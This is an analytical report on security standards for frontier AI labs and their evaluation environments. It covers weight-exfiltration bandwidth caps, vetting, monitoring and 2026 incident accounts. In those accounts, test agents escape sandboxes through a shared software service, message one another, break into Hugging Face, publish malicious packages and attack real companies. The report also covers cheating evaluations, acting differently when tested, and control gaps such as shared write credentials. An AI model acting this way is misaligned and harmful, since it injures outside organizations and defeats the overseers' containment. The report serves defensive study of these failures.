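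The CNSS baselines already limit a server to programs on an approved list. The signatures and the ban on live coding go further, but the draft acknowledges that a compromised host computer might still combine individually harmless operations into something that leaks weights. The draft suggests that chips could check that operations run in an approved order, or that the lab could permit only larger blocks of code that it has verified as a whole. It is not yet known whether either remedy would work for ordinary training and research.

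Some of the hardware does not exist yet either. The draft calls for AI chips that protect their own memory even when an intruder controls the computer around them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor for part of that protection, and commercial vendors do not design against physical attacks. Chip makers need years to add such features, so labs would have to ask for them now. Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with leading labs, according to a biography published by MATS, a research training program. On the RAND side, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level.

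The draft also adopts the two-person rule for access, AC-3(2), which no CNSS baseline includes. The lab lists the actions that need two people, but the draft emphasizes operations involving covered models and the keys that protect those models. For any operation on weights, at least one of the two people must come from the most heavily vetted group of staff.

### Ninety-three days for a terabyte

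The most distinctive control is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Because hardware enforces the limit, it holds even if an intruder controls every computer inside.

The argument for it is arithmetic. One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits. Over a link that carries 1 million bits per second (1 megabit), sending them takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. In general:

days ≈ 93 × (size in terabytes) ÷ (speed in megabits per second)

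The same link can carry about 20,000 words per second, far more than a team of evaluators could read. The cap works because model weights are far larger than most answers.

The 1-megabit figure is only an illustration. Thiergart and colleagues ask each lab to work out its own limit from the size of its models and the attackers it expects. The 93 days needed to steal a terabyte at that speed may be too short a delay, because the attacker they assume can spend years on an operation, and RAND notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. Stretching the theft over five years would mean limiting the link to about 50,000 bits per second, roughly the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem. That would still carry around 1,000 words a second, which would probably be enough for a small test cluster that sends out only scores and selected answers.

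A lab doing this calculation should use the smallest version of the model that would still be worth stealing. Engineers often store weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, and a copy a quarter of the size would cut the time from 93 days to 23. If several enclaves hold the same model, the lab should use the combined speed of all their links.

Fine-tuning can invalidate the calculation because some methods produce a small file of changes instead of a full new set of weights. A 100-megabyte file would cross the 1-megabit-per-second link in about 13 minutes, and anyone who already had the original model could use it. The paper acknowledges that the cap assumes protected models are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and that a lab needs other controls where this is false.

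Some legitimate data is also too big to export quickly over the link. For a hypothetical model with 100 layers that produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per layer, exporting the internal activity for a single word would take 16 seconds, and for a 1,000-word document more than four hours. The draft proposes processing such data inside the enclave and sending out only the result. Anything too large for the link must travel on encrypted disks, and its security then depends on the people who carry them.

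RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits of this kind. Some called them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. The concern about harm applies most strongly to companies that serve millions of customers from the same machines, and much less to a cluster that exists to test a model, because text and scores need little capacity.

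### Secrets too small for the cap

Two pages of notes would cross the same link in about a twentieth of a second. A bandwidth cap does not protect secrets that small, some of which are very valuable.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied one group of such secrets, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, which they call algorithmic insights. They report that between 2012 and 2023, these improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. An insight may fit into a few sentences and can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The researchers list 44 attack vectors, including six new to the RAND framework, such as reading over someone's shoulder and drawing information out of former employees. The 20 experts they consulted worried most about human intelligence, including staff who accidentally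 reveal information at conferences or social events.

Testing also produces insights, because evaluators look for the prompts, software tools and cheap fine-tuning that draw out a model's full capabilities. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out these methods as ones that may deserve special care, because a small team could apply them to models that anyone can download. Test results pose the same problem, since a dangerous answer, or a list of the questions that produced one, is only a few pages of text.

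The main proposed remedy is to compartmentalize information, dividing it so that few people know all of it. Five proposed insight security levels parallel the levels for weights. At the second level, teams informally share sensitive work only with those who need it. The third adds formal labels and named compartments, and forbids personal devices and removable storage. The fourth uses encryption to separate compartments. At the fifth, nobody may work remotely on the protected insights or in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and the lab may need living quarters on site. The experts disagreed about whether the secrets justified the upper levels, but did not dispute that those levels would be costly.

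A lab may choose different levels for weights and insights. That seems sensible for a test cluster, which could combine a strict cap on the link with ordinary need-to-know rules for the findings. But the exposure of small secrets should then be documented for the authorizing official as a remaining risk, because the cap can easily give the impression that nothing gets out.

### Private vetting and a private accreditor

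Labs cannot grant government clearances, so Thiergart and colleagues propose five sensitivity levels for staff, from SenL-1 for basic access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the one for US clearance applicants. Screening for the top two levels adds interviews with the person and their references. The lab repeats the screening every 18 months for the lowest level and every 13 months for the highest. Duties increase with the level: SenL-3 staff report foreign contacts, SenL-4 staff give notice of travel, and SenL-5 staff accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times.

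The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* describes two ways to screen the most sensitive staff. In the first, the government investigates them under a formal partnership, which would give the strongest assurance but might need a new law. The second is a private scheme, which a lab can start without waiting for anyone else. The paper presents this scheme as the strongest substitute a private company can manage, but questions whether it is enough against the attacker it considers. The online edition discusses that doubt at greater length.

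The draft follows the government's rules for building SCIFs but changes who approves the result. The lab's chief security officer or the site's security manager replaces the government as accreditation authority, so an employee certifies the company's own building. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still lists whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

The accreditor's job is also narrower than an authorizing official's. The draft places the role in its rules for facilities, and version 0.1 assigns no one to review the whole computer system and accept the remaining risk in writing. A lab that adopted the draft would have to take that step from the Risk Management Framework, and would be wise to give it to someone other than the person who certified the building.

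### NIST's route through supercomputing

NIST has started instead from supercomputers, which, like AI data centers, join thousands of processors by fast networks and run large jobs in parallel. It already has a security overlay for supercomputers, SP 800-234, which it developed with other agencies, national laboratories, companies and universities. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) examines how AI data centers differ from supercomputers and what new security problems follow. NIST issued the analysis as a draft, SP 800-239, in July 2026 and took comments until September 25. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, prepared the draft jointly with the agency's computer security staff.

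They divide an AI data center into the same four zones that NIST uses for supercomputers:

- The computing zone holds the servers, their AI chips and the fast networks between them.
- The data storage zone holds training data, models and other files.
- The access zone is where users and administrators log in and where data arrives or leaves.
- The management zone runs the software that configures servers, schedules jobs, handles accounts and monitors the system.

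An AI data center has more chips, and more kinds of chips, than a supercomputer, and it relies on specialized software libraries for training and running models. Its access zone handles much more work. Its storage zone often fetches outside data while a model is running and may share models with other organizations. Model weights are present in the computing zone as well as in storage, because the chips keep working copies in their fast memory. If a lab drew its authorization boundary around only the storage servers, those copies would be outside it.

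Guo and Tomlinson analyze threats that include attacks on two components beneath the operating system, the firmware that starts a server and the controller that lets administrators manage it remotely. They pair the threats with possible solutions and basic recommendations, but their draft does not set requirements. NIST plans to base its security guidelines for AI data centers on the draft.

The two drafts cover mostly different parts of the problem. Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft leaves out the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff, which NIST will address separately. Version 0.1 of the SL5 draft concentrates on most of these but has little on the everyday administration of a cluster. The drafts also describe different kinds of facility. NIST's data center is connected to outside networks and routinely exchanges data over them, while an SL5 network has no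 such connection and takes in outside data only after screening.

For a lab with a research cluster today, the four zones are probably more useful for drawing a boundary, while the enclave is the better model for the small part that holds dangerous weights. An enclave spans more than one zone because it contains both computing and storage. If the scheduler that starts its jobs runs on the general cluster, whoever controls that scheduler has a way into the enclave. The enclave therefore needs its own management software, or at least a very narrow channel for accepting jobs.

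### When the model is the intruder

All of this concerns people who want to steal something. Thiergart and colleagues recognize that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems, and they class it as a kind of insider threat. But they state that this revision contains no measures specific to misaligned AI. The SL5 Task Force's *Threat Model*, in the online edition, contains the same statement. Thiergart and colleagues expect the defenses against states to overlap substantially with those against misaligned models.

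It is fair to expect these security measures to help prevent a model from escaping. A model on a network without outside connections has no ordinary route to other people's computers, and the bandwidth cap slows a model trying to send out its own weights just as it slows a spy trying to steal them. The draft standards also require shielded cabinets around the enclave's computers, mainly to prevent eavesdropping on electronic emissions, but they also cite the possibility that an advanced model might use those emissions to communicate covertly.

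The draft suits evaluation work less well. It counts jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), poisoned training data and similar material as malicious code. A lab has to hold all incoming data in a separate staging area, screen it, and keep out whatever fails. This protects a research network well, but a team testing whether a model resists jailbreaks needs to bring them in. The draft lets human reviewers clear data that the automatic screen has stopped. A test institute would need this constantly, so its security plan should include a standing procedure for test material, with limits on which machines may receive it.

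The larger gap is in how the draft secures the machines where a model acts. When a covered model designs and runs experiments, its code runs outside the weight enclave, on the wider SL5 network, and does not need full human review first. The draft calls for "confined" physical or virtual machines with limited privileges but says little about how to confine them. It does not require a separate account for each test run, a record of every command the model issues, or an automatic stop when monitoring fails. If a model broke out of its confined machine, the air gap would keep it off the public internet, but it could still reach other research systems on the same network, possibly in several cities.

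A lab can fill part of this gap with two controls from the general catalog: the default block on connections (SC-7(5)), extended to the lab's own systems, and the automatic stop when logging fails (AU-5(4)). Both matter more for an evaluation environment than shielded cabinets, but neither is among the 43 controls, so the lab has to add them itself.

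## What incident reports and tests show about evaluation environments

Between January and July 2026, AI models under test acted against real organizations from three sets of testing environments. OpenAI ran one, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran another, and a contractor called Irregular built the third for several AI companies. In the cases with detailed public accounts, the testers had switched off the filters that normally stop a model from carrying out cyberattacks so they could measure its full ability, which left the environment as the main safeguard. The environments failed for different reasons, and an assessor would probably have spotted some of the faults before launch but would probably have missed others.

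### OpenAI's shared software service

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct route to the internet. Each sandbox gave an agent (a model working through a task with software tools) a command line. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI hosted an internal service that supplied it. The sandboxes could reach that service, which could reach the internet. From July 8, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the service to get outside.

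They then looked for answers to the test. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing which model was behind it, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). OpenAI's staff received an alert about activity on their own systems on July 19 and connected the two events the next day.

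OpenAI had received warnings much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the software service to exchange messages with other agents, and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On July 5, after the service crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, fixed the flaws they knew about and let cyber tests resume on July 7, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

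Most of the relevant controls existed. The default block on outgoing connections, SC-7(5), stopped an agent's attempt to connect directly but not indirect connections through the software service. Least privilege, AC-6, was weak because many runs shared one credential that let agents write to the service when they only needed to download from it. This shared write access also undermined SC-4, which should stop information from passing between users of a shared resource, and agents in separate runs left one another notes, tools and stolen credentials. The incident response controls produced alerts and investigations, but nobody used them to stop the tests permanently.

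An assessor would probably not have found the unknown flaw. A careful assessor would probably have listed the shared credential and the service's outside connection, which were more ordinary weaknesses. Anyone drawing the authorization boundary would also have had to decide whether the service fell inside it. But an authorizing official might not have insisted on fixing either weakness, since OpenAI believed at the time that its controls balanced security and usefulness.

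The restart on July 7 was a better opportunity to intervene, because the responders knew by then that a test had led to the takeover of part of the environment meant to contain it. Under the Risk Management Framework (RMF), an official could have revoked the authorization and demanded a new assessment. At OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages, and testing restarted within two days.

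### An open connection at the UK institute

In AISI's tests, seven models tried to break into simulated networks in a total of 122 runs. AISI used virtual machines to separate the agents from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them. The agents did not need to break out to reach the internet, because AISI had deliberately given them access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents had to download tools, and AISI wanted to test them under the conditions a capable human attacker would have.

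In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it concedes that several cases came close and that human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, prevented harm.

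The behavior began on July 25. Three days later, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour.

In this case, SC-7(5) was deliberately left out. The agents also lacked rules for using the connection. In an account of its models' part in the incident, OpenAI (2026) notes that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain what they could do on the open internet. For people, the control catalog covers this in PL-4, which requires an organization to give its users written rules of behavior.

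An assessor would have found the open connection at once, since nobody was hiding it. The mistake was accepting the risk. AISI acknowledges that it had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Authorizations have time limits to force such a review, but the US military's three-year limit would be far too long here. A test institute would do better to end the authorization whenever a substantially more capable model arrives.

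An official reviewing the risk in July would have had relevant evidence. On July 21, four days before the first of these actions, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In March it had released a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox, but good results on such a benchmark are little reassurance if an agent already has an open connection.

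### One contractor, four companies

Anthropic's cases all came from tests built by Irregular, which specializes in testing the security risks of AI models. A model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional organization's network. Its instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

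The table summarizes the four cases as Anthropic described them in September, in a longer assessment that corrected parts of the July account.

| Model | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | No more severe than the other three, on a preliminary assessment |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target | Copied user data in bulk and deleted records |
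| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software registry | 15 real systems ran it, and the model entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated outside systems | Stopped once it recognized that they were real |

Anthropic began looking on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and found three of the cases among 141,006 test runs. It initially reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. The search missed a group of transcripts. In August, Anthropic's staff discovered the fourth case, from January, while gathering material for an investigation by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

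An assessment before launch would probably have caught this fault. SC-7(5) was missing by accident, and trying to open an outside web page from one of the test machines would have revealed it in seconds. But everybody involved believed the environment was closed, so someone would have had to test that belief. SA-9, the control for outside service providers, requires the customer to keep checking that a provider's safeguards work.

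There was also time to intervene, since the runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. But Anthropic's automated reviews of such tests generally covered only a sample of transcripts, and took place afterward. Log review is an ordinary control (AU-6).

The confusion over names would have been harder to prevent by inspection. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company usually checks whether a fictional name belongs to a real business, but this time it overlooked a little-known domain. People keep registering new domains, so a name that passes the check at launch may fail it a month later. The overlap would have done no harm on a closed network.

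Three other developers had similar problems in Irregular's tests. OpenAI learned on July 29 that its models had broken into a real website. Meta confirmed a case to Fortune (2026), which reported that Irregular had accidentally given the model internet access. Meta would not disclose more about what its model did, according to an NPR interview carried by WUWM (2026), so outsiders cannot judge the harm. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, as Willison also reports.

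In authorization terms, all four companies relied on an inherited control, meaning one supplied by their shared platform, and it did not work. The fault affected every customer of the platform, and each may assume that another has checked the control. Reciprocity, in which one organization accepts another's security assessment, would have made things worse unless the original assessor had tested the connection.

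### Tests without a solution

The incidents had another cause that the government's controls do not address. Agents tended to look outside when they couldn't solve the task inside.

OpenAI's figures are the clearest. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their improvised messages, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents could become more likely to join in the longer they reasoned about a task.

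At AISI, errors in some prompts led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the errors only partly explain this behavior. In two of Anthropic's cases, the model turned to the internet after it had trouble reaching its intended target.

Anthropic later recreated the situation with a faulty exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent. Everything in the exercise was simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world, but the results suggest that a faulty test is a security problem as well as a scientific one.

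An assessor who examined only the computers would miss this. A lab could require each test's designer to submit a working solution with the security plan, and have someone run the solution in the finished environment before any model tries the task. For problems that no human has solved, where this check is impossible, the plan could instead include a time limit and a way for the agent to report that it is stuck.

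### How the testers changed their environments

AISI announced its first changes in August and published an update on the completed and remaining work, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, on October 1. The largest change is to internet access, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says is no longer open by default in the institute's cyber tests. Staff now have to justify connecting a test to the internet.

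The institute also decided to add layers of protection around its virtual machines. It planned to extend the detailed network traffic restrictions it already used in other evaluations to its cyber ranges, and to add live monitoring there that can block an action. Test designers must assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and limit in advance how far it could get. They must also check that the task is specified correctly and that the intended route to a solution works. In August, AISI still had to build several of these protections and was auditing past evaluations for similar behavior it might have missed.

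OpenAI removed the shared software service from the affected environment and at first blocked all outgoing traffic. Under its new design, high-risk tests may not access the internet, directly or indirectly, except through a service that supplies stored copies of web content for specific workflows. Model-written code must run in virtual machines behind two separate sets of network restrictions, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster, so that an agent that gets past the first is still restricted by the second. Other controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

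These changes address the weakness an assessor could have found in OpenAI's old design, which was that a supporting service had its own way out. OpenAI is also developing tools that use its models to attack its research environments regularly, which gives it a better chance of finding unknown flaws before they surface during a test. It also plans to specify who may pause a test after an incident and who may approve the restart. In early July, nobody at OpenAI was clearly responsible for approving a restart, a role close to that of an authorizing official.

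Anthropic's changes reach beyond its own systems. As it explains in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It now asks every outside organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a common set of practices:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default and connects only to the model itself. The tester verifies this before every evaluation.
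- Before testing begins, the model tries to escape from the sandbox under close human supervision, ideally with a second sandbox around the first.
- The tester confirms that the task has a solution.
- The prompt states the limits as instructions. It tells the model not to use the internet instead of claiming that there is none.
- A monitor watches each run and can end it.

This list is close to a control baseline for evaluation environments and covers several things that the draft SL5 standard leaves out. But the partners do the checking themselves, so no independent party has to agree that an environment is ready. A lab could require independent approval without changing the list.

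Cutting off internet access may also make tests less informative. In Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), some security experts argue that isolating models could hide their real capabilities. Irregular similarly argues that tests without internet access are less realistic because real attackers use the internet. Anthropic leaves room for exceptions if it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

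The objection is strongest for tests of a complete attack, where finding information online is part of the skill. It is weaker where agents need a connection mainly to download tools, because staff can load the tools beforehand. OpenAI's experience suggests that doing this safely means giving each run its own software store, which has no outside connection and which agents can read but not write to. One-way hardware, described in control AC-4(7), would let staff add packages without opening a route out.

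### The cases that nobody counted

This evidence comes from a handful of incidents, and most of the details come from the organizations responsible. However, Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems independently, and GitHub, which hosts the open-source project in the AISI case, confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. The incidents therefore seem unlikely to have been publicity stunts, a possibility some commentators raised, according to the legal news service Out-Law. There is much less outside confirmation for the cases at Irregular.

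The accounts of those cases also differ. Irregular traces the underlying issue to a single test scenario, while Anthropic reports that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. By the issue, Irregular may mean only the overlap in names, but the difference makes it harder to tell whether one environment was faulty or several.

No one can calculate a general failure rate. Agents exceeded their limits in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or about 8 percent. Anthropic's first search found 6 such runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and missed a case. Every AISI run had an open connection, whereas Anthropic's total included every run in which it thought a model could have obtained one. The two rates reflect the environments and the counting methods more than the models.

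Near misses are even harder to count. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests, it found sandbox misconfigurations that models had used without compromising anything outside the sandbox. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) adds four kinds of less serious behavior. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the cases involved US government sites, and Anthropic judged the impact minimal. OpenAI's early warnings in May and June were also near misses, and the public learned of them only because a serious incident followed.

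Organizations that search harder will report more cases, so a short list may mean either good security or poor records. In August 2026 the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter on the Meta case that called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose. A duty that covered near misses would especially help assessors, who could see which controls had almost failed before anyone was harmed.

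### A sandbox with a deliberate weakness

Real incidents are rare and hard to compare, so Anthropic also stages them. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives a model a routine software task in a sandbox with an intentional weakness, where something outside the sandbox would help the model finish. According to *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026), the test uses 26 such environments, and Anthropic now runs it on every new Claude model before release.

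The newest models do much better than some of their predecessors. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, was less likely to escape in controlled tests. O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that, in Siren, recent Claude models that reach outside then behave in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models did.

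Faisal reports that recent Claude models reached outside the test environment in 21 to 32 percent of Siren's scenarios and misused what they found in 0.6 to 1.6 percent. An official given a single "escape rate" should therefore ask which of these events it counts.

A weakened sandbox is a good way to compare models, because each one has the same opportunity to reach outside it. A lab can also use it to compare precautions. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tried describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, checking its actions before they ran, and giving it a way to report weaknesses. Simple measures like these reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96 percent. A reduction of that size would lower a rate of 30 percent to about 1 percent.

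The test can't establish whether a lab's real sandbox is secure, because the test's designers planted the weakness. An assessor has to look for real weaknesses separately. The test also uses routine software work, while the serious incidents of 2026 happened during exercises in which a model was told to attack something. A model that behaves well during routine work may not do so during an attack exercise.

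Models may also behave differently because they recognize a test. In 43 percent of the transcripts from Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, the company's analysis linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the 43 percent figure and criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior. Those audits are separate from the sandbox test, but the rates in real use could be higher or lower than those in the sandbox test.

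Progress at one company also doesn't carry over to another. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A test institute that receives models from several developers can't assume that the next model will make fewer unsanctioned attacks.

Even a low rate of misuse adds up over many runs. If a model had a 1 percent chance of misusing something outside the test environment in each run, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one misuse in 100 runs would be about 63 percent. Labs run these tests thousands of times, so closing the connection is safer than relying on the model not to misuse it.

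## Continuous monitoring: what is required and how well it works

An authorization to operate is based on the system as it was when assessors examined it. But an evaluation environment soon changes as engineers update the software and researchers load new models, and someone may open a connection that was closed at the last inspection. This is why the last step of the Risk Management Framework is continuous monitoring, which lasts as long as the system runs.

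### What agencies must check, and how often

Under NIST's 2011 guide to continuous monitoring, SP 800-137, agencies have to check each control often enough to support decisions about risk. Despite the word "continuous", that can mean once a year for some controls.

An agency begins with a written strategy and then decides what to measure and how often. It collects the data, analyzes and reports the results, responds to them, and periodically revises the strategy. NIST lets the agency set the intervals but advises checking a control more frequently if it changes often, if the system is highly sensitive, if assessors have already found weaknesses in the control, or if there is new information about threats. On an evaluation cluster, the rules for outgoing network traffic could easily meet all four criteria, while the fence around the building probably meets one.

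Monitoring results go to the authorizing official and other senior security staff, either on a schedule or in response to an event. The official then decides whether the authorization remains valid.

FedRAMP, the federal program for approving commercial cloud services, fills in many of the blanks that NIST leaves. These are some of the minimum frequencies in its High baseline, which RAND included in its benchmark for SL4:

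| Control | What staff check | How often, at least |
|---|---|---|
| RA-5 | Whether the software has known flaws | Monthly |
| AU-6 | Whether the logs show suspicious activity | Weekly |
| AC-2 | Whether each account should still exist | Monthly for administrators, every six months for others |
| CM-8 | Whether the inventory of equipment and software is correct | Monthly |

Three of these intervals would be tolerable on a test cluster, but a weekly log review would be too infrequent, at least on the machines where models act. The runs in which Anthropic's models entered real systems involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about three days after they first got onto the internet. A weekly review could easily have come too late to stop any of these intrusions.

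Some changes require the official to make a new decision about a system. NIST calls a change significant if it is likely to have a substantive effect on security. Its examples include a new operating system, different network services, new hardware, and a new kind of information on the system. Events outside the system count too, such as a move to another building or a credible report that someone is targeting the organization.

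None of these examples covers loading a more capable AI model. Doing so might not change the hardware or network settings, so an owner who read the list literally could do it without telling anyone. A lab should add new models to its own list of triggers, along with any new route to the outside and any alert that suggests a model has left its sandbox.

A model also changes while it is still in training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. The word "continue" matters because an approval given at the start of a long run would apply to a model that has since changed. OpenAI says it is still working toward full safety cases, the detailed risk arguments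 that industries such as nuclear power rely on.

### Approving the process instead of each update

Software teams often release updates faster than an official can review them. In 2018 Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that develops software, established an approach called continuous authorization (cATO). As Carroll recounts, the authorization covered the unit's development pipeline, the steps that code goes through on its way into use. Developers could then release validated updates without seeking a new authorization for each one.

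The Department of Defense issued criteria for the whole department in 2024. A team that wants continuous authorization must show that:

- it monitors its security controls continuously;
- it practices active cyber defense, which means looking for intruders and responding to them while the system runs;
- it builds its software through a secure pipeline, with security checks in every release (an approach called DevSecOps).

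The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which the Pentagon announced in September 2025, extends this thinking to the entire approval process. Automated monitoring is supposed to start when a system enters service, with live dashboards showing its condition to the people responsible. Carroll lists ten principles behind the Construct, including automation, critical controls, and the inheritance of controls from shared services. Carroll considers it the most comprehensive reform so far but too new to judge, and expects it to work best for cloud software that fits into established government platforms. The software that manages a lab's tests may be similar enough to benefit, but the AI chips and the networks between them are a poorer fit.

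Suppose an engineer at an AI lab wants to update the program that creates a fresh sandbox for each test run. The update fixes a security flaw but also changes the sandbox's network settings.

Under periodic review, the engineer must first decide whether the change is significant. Carroll notes that the term lacks a precise definition and that officials' staff may not have time for a reassessment. The team can release the update and defend its reading of the rule later, or hold it for months while the flawed version keeps running. If the team releases the update and the new settings open a route to the internet, the next scheduled assessment may be a year or more away.

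Under continuous authorization, a second engineer reviews the code and the pipeline scans it for known flaws. The pipeline then builds a trial sandbox, tries to reach an outside web page from it, and rejects the update if it succeeds. If the update passes, the pipeline signs it and installs it on a few machines, and a monitoring tool compares their settings with the approved ones before the pipeline updates the rest. The process might take an afternoon. The official can see the results but does not have to sign anything unless the engineer requests something the authorization doesn't cover, such as a connection to the internet.

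The second arrangement is clearly better at catching faults like the one that exposed Irregular's customers, in which machines that everyone thought were offline were actually online. It is weaker against faults that nobody has written a test for. For example, when OpenAI's staff rebuilt their software service in July, they fixed the flaws they knew about, and an automated pipeline might well have approved the result. The pipeline also becomes a target, since anyone who controls it can approve their own code.

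Carroll points out that the 2024 criteria for continuous authorization speed up only what comes after the first approval. A lab with a new cluster would therefore still need a full assessment before it could make updates without separate approval for each one.

### A duty that agencies rarely fulfill

Continuous monitoring became a formal requirement in 2014. More than a decade later, Carroll concludes that agencies rarely achieve it. Officials authorize systems for one to three years and review each one again when its authorization expires, which is roughly the practice the requirement was meant to end.

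Carroll gives several reasons. Much of the checking is manual, and the staff who do it also have to handle new approvals. Programs often don't automate the checks at the start, when it would be easiest. Security teams also ask for administrator access to applications they don't fully understand, and the people who run those applications fear that the teams will cause outages, which monitoring is meant to prevent. A research group could reasonably fear the same kind of disruption to a long training run.

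When a system inherits evidence from a shared service, it is harder to notice that the evidence is out of date. In Carroll's hypothetical, a program manager copies a cloud provider's assessment into the program's file by hand, and nothing updates the copy when the provider is reassessed. A lab that rents its test environment from a contractor would have this problem from the start.

Carroll bases this conclusion on documents and practitioners' experience, not a count of systems, and found no baseline data even on how long approvals take. Small audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) are consistent with it. In 2020 the GAO examined three agencies in a government-wide program that supplies monitoring tools. All three had generally installed the tools, but none had met all the key requirements or adequately tracked its own hardware. In 2023 the GAO examined cloud systems at four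 departments and found that they had plans for continuous monitoring but did not always carry them out.

However, Carroll reports that some intelligence agencies already monitor systems in real time and produce the paperwork automatically from tools they need to run the systems anyway. A lab would probably do best to copy this approach, because it doesn't depend on anyone finding time to fill in a form. An authorizing official at a lab could require working monitoring, with staff and money behind it, before approving a system, instead of accepting a plan to build it later.

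### Watching the model

Government monitoring covers accounts, software versions, settings and logs. All of these can be in order while a model attacks someone else's server through a connection it is allowed to use, as happened at AISI. Labs therefore also have to monitor what the model does.

How well monitoring works depends partly on the model. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the usual method is to have one AI model review the commands another model issues and the reasoning text in which that model plans them. The review can happen after the run, which helps with investigations, or during it, which gives someone a chance to step in.

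AISI's general security monitoring took three days to catch the institute's July incident. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests and set conditions for resuming them, including real-time monitoring of evaluations. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had made the promised changes by October 1, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing. Its design calls for monitoring that can block an action without waiting for a person to read an alert.

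This is close to what an authorizing official does when suspending a system and setting conditions for its return. The main difference is that the institute set its own conditions and announced that it had met them.

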